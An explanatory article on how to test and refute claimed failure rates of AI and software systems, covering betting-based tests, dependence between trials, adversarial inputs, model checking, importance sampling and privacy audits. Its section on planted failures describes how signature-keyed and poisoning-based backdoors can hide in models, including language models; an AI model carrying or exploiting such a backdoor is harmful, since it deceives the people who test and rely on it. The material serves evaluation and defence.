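If the failure rate is exactly as claimed, the challenger breaks even on average. If the rate is lower, failures are rarer and the challenger loses on average. So the challenger cannot expect to profit if the claim is true.

Suppose two failures happen in the first 20,000 trials. The failures multiply the money by 10,000, and the 19,998 successes shrink it to about 13.8% of that, so the score is about 1,380. With one failure it would be 13.8, and with none 0.138.

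A score refutes the claim at error level α if it reaches 1/α. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if a bet is at best fair, the probability that the score *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the example of doubling one's money, which has at most a one-half chance of ever happening in a sequence of fair bets. For an error level of 1%, the threshold is 100, and the score of 1,380 is well above it.

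*Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper about AI agents that reuse stored solutions, gives a one-line proof. Suppose the challenger stops on reaching 100 or after some large number of trials. Since the bets are at best fair, the average final score is at most 1. Scores can't be negative, so if more than 1% of challengers reached 100, the average would be above 1. At most 1% can therefore reach 100 in any number of trials, so the same limit holds for an endless game.

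The challenger can therefore check the score after every trial, stop at any time, or resume later. Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid. But the guarantee covers only one score, so a contest with many challengers needs a further rule because each has a chance of a lucky run.

This freedom requires stronger evidence. With this bet, two failures are enough only if both happen in about the first 46,500 trials, while the fixed test allows 148,000. If the true rate is one in 10,000, however, the score reaches 100 after only about 21,000 trials on average.

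### Choosing a bet

The bet above is designed for a true rate of one in 10,000. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the claim is still false by a factor of ten, but the challenger's money tends to shrink because the losses between failures outweigh the gains. A badly chosen bet can therefore miss a false claim, but it can't raise the error level, because no bet has a positive expected profit when the claim is true.

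A challenger who doesn't know the true failure rate can split the money between several bets. For example, the challenger could put half on a rate of one in 10,000 and half on a rate of one in 100,000. Each failure multiplies the money in the second bet by 10. After two failures in 20,000 trials, that bet has a score of about 84, which isn't enough by itself to refute the claimed rate. The average score of the two bets is about 730. Ramdas and colleagues stress that the challenger must choose the shares before seeing the data.

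The bet can also change from trial to trial, as long as the challenger sets each one using only earlier results. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses this freedom to choose which prompts to label next when testing an update to a language model. Its score has the general form

Wₙ = Π (1 + λᵢ(Zᵢ − δ)), multiplied over i from 1 to n,

where Zᵢ is an estimate from the i-th label, δ is the limit under test and λᵢ is the size of the bet. The test rejects the hypothesis when Wₙ reaches 1/α.

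The developer can bet too, against the hypothesis that the failure rate is one in a million or more. The boldest bet stakes everything on each trial's success. At fair odds, each success multiplies the score by 1/0.999999, so the score reaches 20, the threshold for 95% confidence, after 3.0 million successes, the same number the rule of three gives. But a single failure permanently reduces the score to zero. Ramdas and colleagues call this strategy "betting the farm" and advise against it.

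A more cautious developer could bet on a failure rate of one in ten million. With no failures, the score then reaches 20 after about 3.3 million trials. A failure cuts the score to a tenth, and making up the loss takes about 2.6 million more trials, but the test can continue. The developer no longer has to decide in advance how many failures to allow.

### Anytime-valid tests of AI systems

Most recent applications to AI involve failure rates far above one in a million. Zhou and colleagues test the claim that a system's accuracy is above a threshold on every group that makes up at least 5% of inputs. An auditor picks a group that looks suspicious, draws a random case from it, and bets that the system will do badly on it. The auditor may change groups after every result.

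In simulations with science questions, an auditor who already knew the weak group could reject the claim after 15 to 25 cases. Zhou and colleagues also tested a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. Because their adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, the result does not directly measure the average failure rate, but it does refute the stronger claim about every group.

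In the same experiments, weak auditors often failed to find the weak group, and the test then correctly reported that the system had passed their audit. A reader could easily mistake that result for proof that the system was sound.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses betting to support a claim about how likely the next session with an AI agent is to produce a *kind* of failure that testers have not seen before. Developers can fix or plan for the failures they know about, so this probability matters when they decide whether to release the agent. The tester bets that the next session will reveal no new kind of failure, and the score grows over a long run of sessions without one.

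Each newly discovered kind of failure lowers the probability of meeting another new one, so the probability being bounded changes during testing. A bet that starts on the first day loses a lot of money while discoveries are frequent, so Li and colleagues spread the stake over many starting dates. With 95% confidence, their upper bound holds at all times simultaneously.

Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. That test used a reference label for every session, and these labels came from AI judges rather than people. When they used a cheaper, less reliable labeller and looked up the reference label for only a sample of sessions, they needed only 896 reference labels but 8,943 sessions. Both results are for a bound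 of one in ten, which is 100,000 times looser than one in a million. They add that no sampling method can limit the expected harm if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

*E-valuator* (2025) applies the same kind of test to the scores that a checking model gives each step of a single agent run. The user can then stop a run early if it is probably going wrong.

### What the trials must be like

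With a betting-based test, the tester doesn't have to fix the sample size in advance. The tester must still detect failures reliably, keep the system unchanged, and draw the trials independently from the right distribution.

Ladkin requires every failure to be detected. If a judge overlooks half of them, 3 million trials without a reported failure support a bound of only two in a million. False alarms can also wrongly refute a claim. A judge who marks one good answer in 10,000 as a failure will make any system, however safe, appear to violate a claim of one in a million.

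The system must also stay the same during testing. Zhao and colleagues point out that manufacturers update self-driving cars while testing them, so the recorded miles come from different versions of the car. One possible defence is that a simple, separate safety system prevents most accidents and does not change, which would keep the overall rate roughly constant, but this claim needs its own evidence.

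With a chatbot, the tester may not know about a change. Some companies sell access to language models through a gateway, which could send requests to a different model without telling the tester. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses a betting test to detect this. When a gateway diverted 30% of requests to a model of another size from the same family, the test detected this after about 28 queries on average, at an error level of 5%. With a limit of 200 queries, it failed to detect a replacement that behaved almost like the original. Such a replacement could still have a different rate of very rare failures.

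### When trials are not independent

A trial needs a clear beginning and end, and its outcome must not depend on earlier trials. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) gives the example of a program with a counter that can go up to 255. If nobody resets the counter, the program runs perfectly until it overflows, and then the program is certain to fail. Resetting the memory before every trial restores independence. For a chatbot, this suggests treating a whole conversation, started afresh, as one trial.

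A long log can therefore contain fewer trials than it seems to. In his 2015 paper, Ladkin considers a company that has run an operating system for 100 million hours without a failure. Those hours are not independent trials, because an operating system microseconds away from an inevitable crash is in a very different state from one that has just started. If they were independent, they would be more than enough to support a limit of one failure in 10 million hours. A complete run from start to shutdown would be a more plausible trial than an hour.

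Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculate how much this can matter. In their model, x is the failure rate and λ is the probability that a failure follows a failure. The probability of n successes in a row is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ = x, the trials are independent and this reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ = 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average, so bursts are a tenth as common as failures. The developer then needs about 30 million trials without a failure, instead of 3 million, to support the one-in-a-million claim. If λ = 1, every trial has the same outcome as the first, so a system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would pass any number of tests with probability 0.9999.

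Test results with no failures can't show which case applies. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* describes three trials in which young children had repeated dental treatments and none had a bad reaction. The researchers had no reactions from which to estimate the correlation between treatments of the same child, so they calculated the upper bound for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. A developer could do the same. If 3 million chatbot requests without a failure came from 300,000 conversations of ten requests each, a correlation of 1 would leave only 300,000 independent trials, enough for a bound of one in 100,000.

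Bayesian methods can take account of such doubts, and of other evidence about the system. In the conservative version that Zhao and colleagues use, an assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation makes the assumptions least favourable to the claim about everything else. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure before testing that the failure rate is at most one in 100 million. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability lies just above one in a million, where a bad system is hardest to detect. About 755,000 independent trials without a failure then raise the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most one in a million to 95%. That is a quarter of the number required under the rule of three. The reduction comes entirely from the prior evidence, so it is only as well justified as the assessor's initial 90% confidence.

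Salako and Zhao consider assessors who want to show that a failure rate is below one in 10,000, but who think there is a 5% probability that the tests are positively correlated. At first, tests without failures raise the assessors' confidence almost as fast as if the tests were independent. But their confidence later peaks, and in the long run it falls towards zero even if no test fails.

The reason is that a very long clean record starts to look suspicious. Even a good system with a small failure rate should eventually fail if the trials are independent, while a bad system with perfectly correlated trials might never fail, for example because the tests are all too easy or the judge can't recognise a failure. This is a worst-case result, since the calculation assigns the 5% doubt to bad systems wherever that most weakens the safety claim. It also assumes that the failure rate can't be exactly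 zero. Salako and Zhao report that doubts about independence seem to matter much less if the assessor thinks the software might have no faults.

### When the inputs are the wrong ones

Even independent trials support a failure rate only for the input distribution they were drawn from. Ladkin's 2022 paper discusses a program that crashes on 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and crashed the next day. Critics had used this example to argue that statistical testing is flawed. Ladkin replies that the date is one of the program's inputs, and that a record without leap days is no basis for confidence about how the program behaves on them.

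A small difference between the two distributions can make the historical record misleading. In his earlier paper, Ladkin describes software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If that combination occasionally occurs in the new setting, the software will fail far more often than the record suggests, even if the new use matches the record in every other respect.

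Kläs and colleagues handle this by assuming the worst. If a fraction q of real inputs comes from outside the tested range, and all of those might fail, the bound on the overall failure rate becomes

p(1 − q) + q,

where p is the bound from testing. In their stop-sign example, the car might cross from Germany into France, or the authorities might redesign the signs. They put q at 0.05%, so to meet the overall target of 0.2%, the tests have to show a failure rate of about 0.15%. For the chatbot, this allowance is much harder to afford. If just one request in a million is of a kind that the tests left out, q alone uses up the entire claimed failure rate, even if the chatbot never fails on anything else.

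## What does an input chosen by an attacker show about a claimed rate?

A failing input found by an attacker usually shows almost nothing about a claimed failure rate, and even a thousand such inputs may have a negligible combined probability.

Suppose a challenger discovers that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions whenever a request ends with a certain string of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings. Even if one request in a thousand ended with 20 random letters, the probability that a request ended with a particular string would be about 5 × 10⁻³². If a thousand strings caused failures, the probability that a request ended with one of them would be about 5 × 10⁻²⁹, so a claimed failure rate of one in a million could still be true.

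The statistical tests for failure rates assume random draws, so they can't use a failure on an input that an attacker chose. In the betting test, a challenger who submits a prompt already known to fail is certain to win, whether the claim is true or false. If each bet pays 100 times the stake, submitting that prompt ten times and betting all the winnings each time would turn one unit of money into 10²⁰, but this would provide no evidence about the failure rate.

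How the challenger found the input can give some information about the failure rate. If the challenger appended random 20-letter strings to requests and about one in 50 caused a failure, then roughly 2% of requests with such endings fail, and the overall rate also depends on how common those requests are. But a more efficient attack uses the results of earlier attempts, or the network's internal calculations, to choose what to try next, so it can find failures that random sampling would almost never find.

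### Rare errors near almost every input

A network can have a tiny failure rate and still have a failure close to almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using an artificial task whose input distribution they knew exactly. Each input was a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network had to decide which sphere the point was on.

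After training on 50 million points, one network classified 20 million new random points without an error. By the rule of three, this gives 95% confidence that its error rate was below about one in 7 million.

Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by moving a random point across the surface of its sphere in up to 1,000 small steps, each chosen to push the network towards the wrong answer. On the inner sphere, the nearest errors they found were on average only 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The errors were on the sphere, so the distribution could in principle have produced them.

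This is possible because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres, where even a region with a small share of the surface comes close to most of the rest. For an error rate μ in n dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues show that the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, this limit is 0.10 for an error rate of one in 100 and 0.27 for one in a billion. Making the network ten million times more accurate therefore allows the errors to be less than three times as far away.

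A challenger can't reverse this argument to refute a claimed rate, because the formula only limits how far away the errors can be. Errors can be very close and still have almost no total probability. An average distance of 0.18 is compatible with any error rate above zero up to about 3 in 100,000. The errors found in the experiment have a total probability of exactly zero, because any single point on a continuous sphere has probability zero. To establish a positive error rate, the challenger would need to find a region of errors and measure its probability.

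Nearby errors are also avoidable. A simpler network, with a structure suited to the task, learned to separate the spheres perfectly when it had enough training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that makes almost no errors on this task, even under attack. The method links any two points that are less than a certain distance apart. Random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 apart and those on the outer sphere about 1.84, so a suitable threshold links nearly all the inner points to each other and leaves the outer ones isolated. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives a general way to turn an accurate classifier into one with a provable limit on errors under attack. On the spheres, however, its guarantee covers smaller changes to the input than the best possible classifier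 could withstand.

### Planted failures

The errors on the spheres were accidents of training, but a dishonest developer can plant failures deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The model performs well when the bank tests it on a random sample of applications. But the company has built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it control the model's answers. The company can get any application approved by slightly changing the last digits of the requested amount, and it sells this service to applicants.

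One way to build a backdoor is to use a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature. If it is, the model gives the answer the keyholder wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can query both models but doesn't have the key can't feasibly find even one input on which they differ. Seeing some of the keyholder's inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

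Such a backdoor has almost no effect on the failure rate. If a random string has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of passing as a valid signature, the backdoor adds at most about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ to the rate. Signed inputs have to be about this rare for the backdoor to stay hidden, because ordinary tests would reveal it if they were common. The keyholder could publish a million applications that the model wrongly approves without refuting a claimed failure rate of one in a million, although any one of them would refute a claim that the model never fails.

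Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that remain hidden from an inspector who has the model's weights and training data. The developer follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from one trained without tampering. These constructions cover networks with one hidden layer, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a construction for deep networks.

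The same reasoning creates a problem for tests of robustness. Suppose a training method always produces a classifier that no small change to an input can fool. If the method allows an undetectable backdoor, someone could produce a second classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from the first, but that can be fooled on every input by some small change. A bank that buys a model from an untrusted supplier therefore can't rule out such a backdoor by testing the model.

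*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a more common type of backdoor is easier to expose. The attacker adds training examples that teach the model to misbehave whenever an input meets a secret condition. The model has to learn this condition from the examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. If the condition is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way.

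Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret condition rose together when the condition was easy, but neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

Someone challenging a claimed rate could use a reconstructed condition to calculate how often ordinary inputs meet it. Getting the examples is difficult because a random sample is unlikely to contain any if the condition is rare, so the defender may have to wait for an attack or find them by deliberate probing. The result also doesn't apply to backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights or plants through the random numbers used in training.

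### Adding up the failures

Found failures do refute a claimed rate if their failure mass is greater than the bound. Take a program whose inputs are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, each 10% less likely than the one before. Input k has probability

0.1 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹.

The claimant says that the failure rate is at most 0.001.

| Inputs known to fail | Failure mass | Does it refute the claim? |
|---|---|---|
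| 50 | 0.00057 | No |
| 50 and 51 | 0.00109 | Yes |
| 44 | 0.00108 | Yes |
| Every input from 67 to 1,066 | 0.00096 | No |

Failures at 50 and 51 together refute the claim with certainty, though a failure at 50 alone does not. The challenger doesn't need an error level because no sampling is involved. Anyone who accepts the input distribution can check this by running the program on the two inputs and adding their probabilities. The thousand failures in the last row don't refute the claim, and no number of further failures on inputs above 67 would.

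Adding up the probabilities of failing inputs can take far less work than random testing. If inputs 50 and 51 are the only ones that fail, the true failure rate is just 9% above the bound. At an error level of 1%, a challenger would need about two million random trials for a 95% chance of rejecting the claim.

The refutation is certain only if the program is deterministic. If a chatbot's answers vary randomly, one bad answer shows only that it sometimes fails on that prompt. The challenger then has to submit the prompt many times to estimate how often the chatbot fails, and the result again needs an error level.

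### Sets of failing runs

Computer scientists use counterexamples of this kind in probabilistic model checking. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the leading tools. The user gives it a model of a system as a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them. The tool then calculates whether a property holds, for example that the probability of reaching an unsafe state is below 0.1.

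If the property is false, the calculated probability doesn't show the engineer why. In *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, Han, Katoen and Damman therefore define a counterexample to "the probability of failure is at most p" as a set of failing runs whose total probability is greater than p. Each run is a path through the states that ends in failure. Unlike a chatbot prompt, it includes all the system's random choices, so it definitely fails.

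They look for the smallest such set by treating the problem as a search for short routes on a map. Each step with probability q gets the length −ln q, so a step with probability 1/2 has length 0.69, one with probability 1/4 has length 1.39, and one with probability 1 has length zero. A run's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, and its length is the sum of their lengths, so the most probable failing run is the shortest route from the start to a failure. Standard route-finding algorithms can find it.

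The algorithm then finds the second shortest route, the third shortest, and so on, and adds up their probabilities until the total exceeds p. Since it always takes the most probable remaining run, no smaller set of runs could reach the same total.

In *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*, Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues work through a small example with a claimed limit of 0.4. These are the first three runs.

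| Probabilities of the steps | Length of the run | Probability of the run | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 1.39 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 1/4, 1, 1/2 | 2.08 | 1/8 | 0.375 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 | 2.77 | 1/16 | 0.4375 |

The third run takes the total past 0.4, so the search stops. The system's true probability of reaching the state is 11/12, but three runs are enough to refute the claim.

If the true probability of failure is greater than p, a finite set of failing runs is always enough to refute a claim that it is at most p or less than p. A finite set may not be enough if the claim is that the probability is strictly less than p and the true probability is exactly p. For example, a system that has a one-half chance of failing at each step will eventually fail with probability 1. A claim that this probability is less than 1 is therefore false, but the probabilities of any finite set of failing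 runs add up to less than 1.

### Why the sets become huge

The number of runs can still be very large, often because the system contains a loop. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of failing in each round and starts another round if it doesn't fail. To show that its probability of ever failing is above 90%, the challenger has to list 230 runs, which differ only in how many safe rounds come before the failure.

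Han and colleagues found much larger sets when they studied a method that computers in a ring use to choose a leader. Each computer picks a number at random, and the one with the highest number that nobody else picked becomes the leader. If no number is unique, they all pick again. In this example, electing a leader counts as the failure.

Four computers choosing from eight numbers can pick in 4,096 ways, and 3,920 of these produce a leader in the first round, which gives a probability of 95.7%. Refuting a claim that the probability of ever electing a leader is at most 95% takes 3,892 of these runs. For a claim of at most 99%, the counterexample must also include runs from the second round, each 4,096 times less likely than a first-round run, and it grows to about 557,000 runs. Han and colleagues point out that nobody could make sense of a counterexample this large.

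They solve this by describing many runs with one expression. For the system that fails in 1% of rounds, "any number of safe rounds, then a failure" covers every failing run, and the total probability of those runs is easy to calculate. Ábrahám and colleagues discuss the alternative of presenting a small part of the model in which the probability of failure already exceeds p.

Somebody challenging a chatbot's claimed failure rate could also describe a class of requests instead of listing them. Suppose one in 10,000 logged requests is about the dose of a particular medicine, and the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 5% of a random sample of these. Failures in this class alone would then make up about 5 in a million of all requests, more than the claimed one in a million. The refutation is no longer certain, because both figures come from samples, but it needs far fewer tests than sampling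 all requests.

### Importance sampling

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. In its framework, an adversary can choose any disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian stepping into the road, but each disturbance has a probability based on data or expert judgement. Importance sampling uses these probabilities to estimate the failure rate from a search for failures.

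The tester draws inputs from a distribution q that favours likely failures, instead of the true distribution D. Each input x gets the weight

w(x) = D(x)/q(x),

which is its true probability divided by the probability with which the tester sampled it. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of draws. If the tester samples an input 100 times too often, each failure there counts for only a hundredth, so the estimate is correct on average.

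In the example with whole numbers, suppose the tester suspects that the failures are at 50 or above and samples only from that range, keeping the inputs' relative probabilities the same. The range has a true probability of 0.0057, so each draw has a weight of 0.0057. If 50 and 51 are the failing inputs, 19% of the draws fail, and the estimate is 0.19 × 0.0057, or about 0.0011, which is the correct rate. The tester needs only about 10,000 draws to refute the claim, compared with two million ordinary trials at the same error level and power.

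Suppose the program also fails on input 10, which has a true probability of 0.039. The true failure rate is then about 0.04, but a tester who samples only inputs of 50 and above would still estimate 0.00109. This underestimate doesn't hurt the challenger, because the failures in the sampled range are enough to refute the claim, but it would invalidate the argument of a claimant, who has to show that the rate is low everywhere.

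Sampling the missing region very rarely isn't much better, because the estimate is correct on average but useless from a single run. If the tester draws input 10 with a probability of one in a million, its weight is about 39,000. There is a 99% chance that 10,000 draws never include input 10, and the estimate is then far too low. If input 10 appears once, it adds 3.9 to the estimated failure rate, even though a probability can't exceed 1.

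A standard solution is to take some of the draws from the true distribution, which limits the size of the weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) takes a share α of the draws from the targeted distribution and the rest from the true one. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). With an even split, the maximum is 2, and input 10 appears in about 2% of the draws.

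Limited weights also make it possible to calculate a confidence bound. With N draws, Dietrich and colleagues show that the failure rate is, with confidence 1 − β, at most

M + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where M is the estimated failure rate, V is the sample variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight.

They first tried this on a simulated car that had to brake behind another, where the failures were concentrated in a small region of starting conditions. The bound approached the true failure rate of about 0.008 much faster than a bound from ordinary sampling. The second test was a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights. Their model of the failure regions missed some failures, and the benefit was small. With a million draws each, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 0.0138 and ordinary sampling gave 0.0143. The true rate was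 about 0.0137.

These failure rates are around one in 100, but the formula is less helpful for very low rates. At 95% confidence, its last term is always more than 8.6/N, so supporting a rate of one in a million would take at least 8.6 million draws, compared with 3 million under the rule of three.

The best distribution to sample from would contain only failures, in proportion to their true probabilities. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* that this distribution is what the tester is trying to discover. Their method builds a fast statistical model of where the system fails, uses it to choose the next test, and updates it with the result. They applied the method to a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo plane, and used it to supplement the evidence for certification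 by the US aviation authority. They varied only the plane's angle of approach and its distance from the runway. They calculated the final failure rate from the statistical model, so the estimate would omit any failure region missing from the model.

### Proof in some regions and samples in the rest

Ray and Thakkar avoid the problem of missed regions by requiring either a proof or an allowance for error for every region. Their tool, DiSE, divides the inputs according to the decisions in the program's code, such as whether a number is below 50. It then uses an automated solver to try to prove that the program behaves the same way on every input in a region. If the solver succeeds, DiSE can calculate the region's exact contribution to the failure rate without sampling it. Otherwise, it can divide the region further or draw random inputs from it.

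DiSE produces an interval for the failure rate. The interval's width depends on the sampling error in the regions it has sampled and the total probability of the regions it has neither sampled nor settled by proof. At each step, DiSE chooses the action that should narrow the interval most for the computation required. Its bounds are anytime-valid, so it can keep going until the interval is narrow enough.

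In the example with whole numbers, the solver might prove that no input below 50 fails. Those inputs account for 99.4% of the probability, so DiSE then samples only from 50 upwards, where one draw gives as much information as about 175 ordinary ones. The solver can also prove that every input in a region fails. If that region has a greater probability than the claimed rate, the claim is certainly false, and nobody has to list the failures one by one.

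The reduction in test runs is largest for very low rates. If a proof covers everything except a region with a probability of 0.001, supporting a rate of one in a billion takes 3 million failure-free runs within that region, instead of 3 billion overall. If the unproved region has a probability of one in a million, the number falls to 3,000. Ray and Thakkar calculated these figures from the formulas and did not run such a test.

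The evaluation of DiSE used 126 small programs from a software verification competition. DiSE found the exact failure rate for 59 of them, compared with 51 for a method that used only proof. Its median uncertainty was ±0.003, compared with ±0.043 for proof alone. DiSE gave a narrower interval than ordinary sampling for 64 programs and a wider one for 62, but sampling had a smaller median uncertainty, ±0.0005. Many of the programs had failure rates close to zero, for which ordinary sampling already gives narrow intervals.

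DiSE did better than ordinary sampling when the true rate was close to the threshold. In one test, the task was to decide whether a program's failure rate, which was 0.0067, was above or below a threshold. DiSE needed about 520 samples however close the threshold was. When the threshold was within 0.0005 of the true rate, 200,000 samples were still not enough for ordinary sampling to decide.

The 126 programs were those left from a collection of 601. Some of the others used features that DiSE doesn't support, including the floating-point arithmetic that neural networks rely on, and 147 took too long. The method could in principle work with other kinds of proof, but these results don't show that it would work for a chatbot.

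### Disputes over the distribution

A small change to the input distribution can stop a counterexample from refuting a claim. In the whole-number example, the claimant might argue that each input is 11% less likely than the one before, instead of 10%. The average input would then be 9.1 instead of 10. Inputs 50 and 51 would have a combined probability of 0.00069, so their failures would no longer refute a claimed rate of 0.001.

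Ray and Thakkar assume that the tester knows the distribution exactly. The competition programs came with no information about how people use them, so Ray and Thakkar invented a distribution in which small numbers were more common than large ones. They leave uncertainty about the distribution to future work. In a real dispute, that uncertainty would widen the interval and could be larger than the sampling error.

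If nobody fixes the distribution in advance, the claimant can dismiss every failure as atypical, for example by saying that ordinary users don't write such prompts or that the car wasn't designed for that combination of weather and traffic. The objection may be correct, but if the claimant can raise it after seeing the failure, no evidence can refute the claim. The simplest protection is to agree beforehand on a program that draws the test inputs. This settles what counts as a random trial, but a challenger who wants to add up the probabilities of failures also needs to know the probability of each input or region.

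Even an agreed distribution can stop matching what users submit once a failure becomes known. In the loan example, hardly any applications contain a valid signature when the bank tests the model. If one applicant in a thousand later buys the company's service, the failure rate rises to at least one in a thousand, although the model hasn't changed. The same can happen without a backdoor. When somebody posts a prompt that makes a chatbot misbehave, the probability that a request contains it could rise from 5 × 10⁻³² to one in 10,000 within days.

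The share of attackers alone can therefore determine whether a claim is true. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and half of these attacks succeed, the overall failure rate is at least 50 in a million. It might still be true that fewer than one in a million requests from ordinary users fail, but that rate would not be a good estimate of how often the chatbot gives dangerous answers. The developer could include attackers in the distribution, but would then have to predict how many there will be and what they will discover, which a per-input claim does not require.

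## How is a guarantee tested when it covers every input but holds only with some probability?

A challenger tests a per-input probabilistic claim by running the system many times on one input, trying to show that it fails more often than the claim allows. Because the claim covers every input, the challenger may pick the worst one, however rare it is and however they found it.

Suppose a developer claims that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer at most 1% of the time, whatever the prompt. A challenger finds a suspicious prompt, decides beforehand to reject the claim if five or more of 100 answers are dangerous, and then submits the prompt 100 times in separate conversations. If the true probability of a dangerous answer to this prompt is 1%, the test rejects the claim only 0.34% of the time. If it is 10%, the test rejects the claim 98% of the time.

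Each run needs fresh randomness. If the program starts its random number generator from the same seed every time, 100 runs on the same input will all give the same result and count as only one run.

### Differential privacy

Researchers have the most practice at refuting claims of this kind in differential privacy, a guarantee for programs that process personal data. Such a program adds random noise to its calculations, so that adding or removing one person's record has little effect on the probability of any result. Formally, a program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

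P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for every set S of possible outputs. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With an ε of 0.21, one person's record can make a result at most about 1.23 times as likely, apart from the allowance δ.

The δ allowed in differential privacy is usually tiny, because a program can leak seriously and still satisfy the definition. *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) gives the example of a program that, with probability δ, reveals exactly which dataset it used, and otherwise outputs zero. This program satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = 0.

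The "input" here is a pair of neighbouring datasets. The challenger may choose both the pair and the set S, but the probabilities come from the program's noise.

### From an attack to a lower bound

A challenger can refute a claimed ε with an attack, a method for guessing which of the two datasets the program used. Suppose the program trains a neural network, and D′ contains one record that D lacks. The challenger trains many networks on each dataset and uses the attack to guess whether each network's training data included the extra record. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of networks trained with the record for which the guess is "yes". The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of networks trained without it for which the guess is "yes".

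If S is the set of networks that get a "yes", the definition requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. Rearranging this gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

An attack with a true positive rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 10% shows that ε is at least ln 3, or about 1.1, if δ is negligible. A less effective attack gives a smaller lower bound on ε, but the bound is still valid.

The challenger can only estimate the TPR and FPR from a sample, and small samples can be very misleading. If the attack guesses "yes" only once and is correct, the estimated FPR is zero and the formula gives an infinite ε. Auditors therefore use a lower confidence bound for the TPR and an upper one for the FPR, usually exact Clopper-Pearson bounds, and divide the error level between the two bounds.

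### A claimed ε of 0.21

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) used this method on Backpropagation Clipping, a new way to train neural networks privately. The published code for Backpropagation Clipping trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy and a claimed guarantee of (0.21, 10⁻⁵), about 30 times better than the state of the art.

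For D they used MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of digits. For D′ they added one more image, with a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They trained 100,000 networks on each dataset and measured each network's error score (the loss) on the extra image. A loss below 2.64 counted as a guess that the network had been trained on that image.

The attack guessed "yes" for 4,922 of the networks trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. If ε were 0.21, as claimed, a false positive rate of 174 in 100,000 would allow a true positive rate of only about 216 in 100,000. After allowing for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the true positive rate was above 4.491% and the false positive rate was below 0.274%. These bounds put ε above 2.79, about 13 times the claimed value, at an error level below one in 10 billion.

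They trained so many networks mainly to get a high lower bound on ε. They estimate that training 1,000 networks, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject an ε of 0.21 with 99% confidence.

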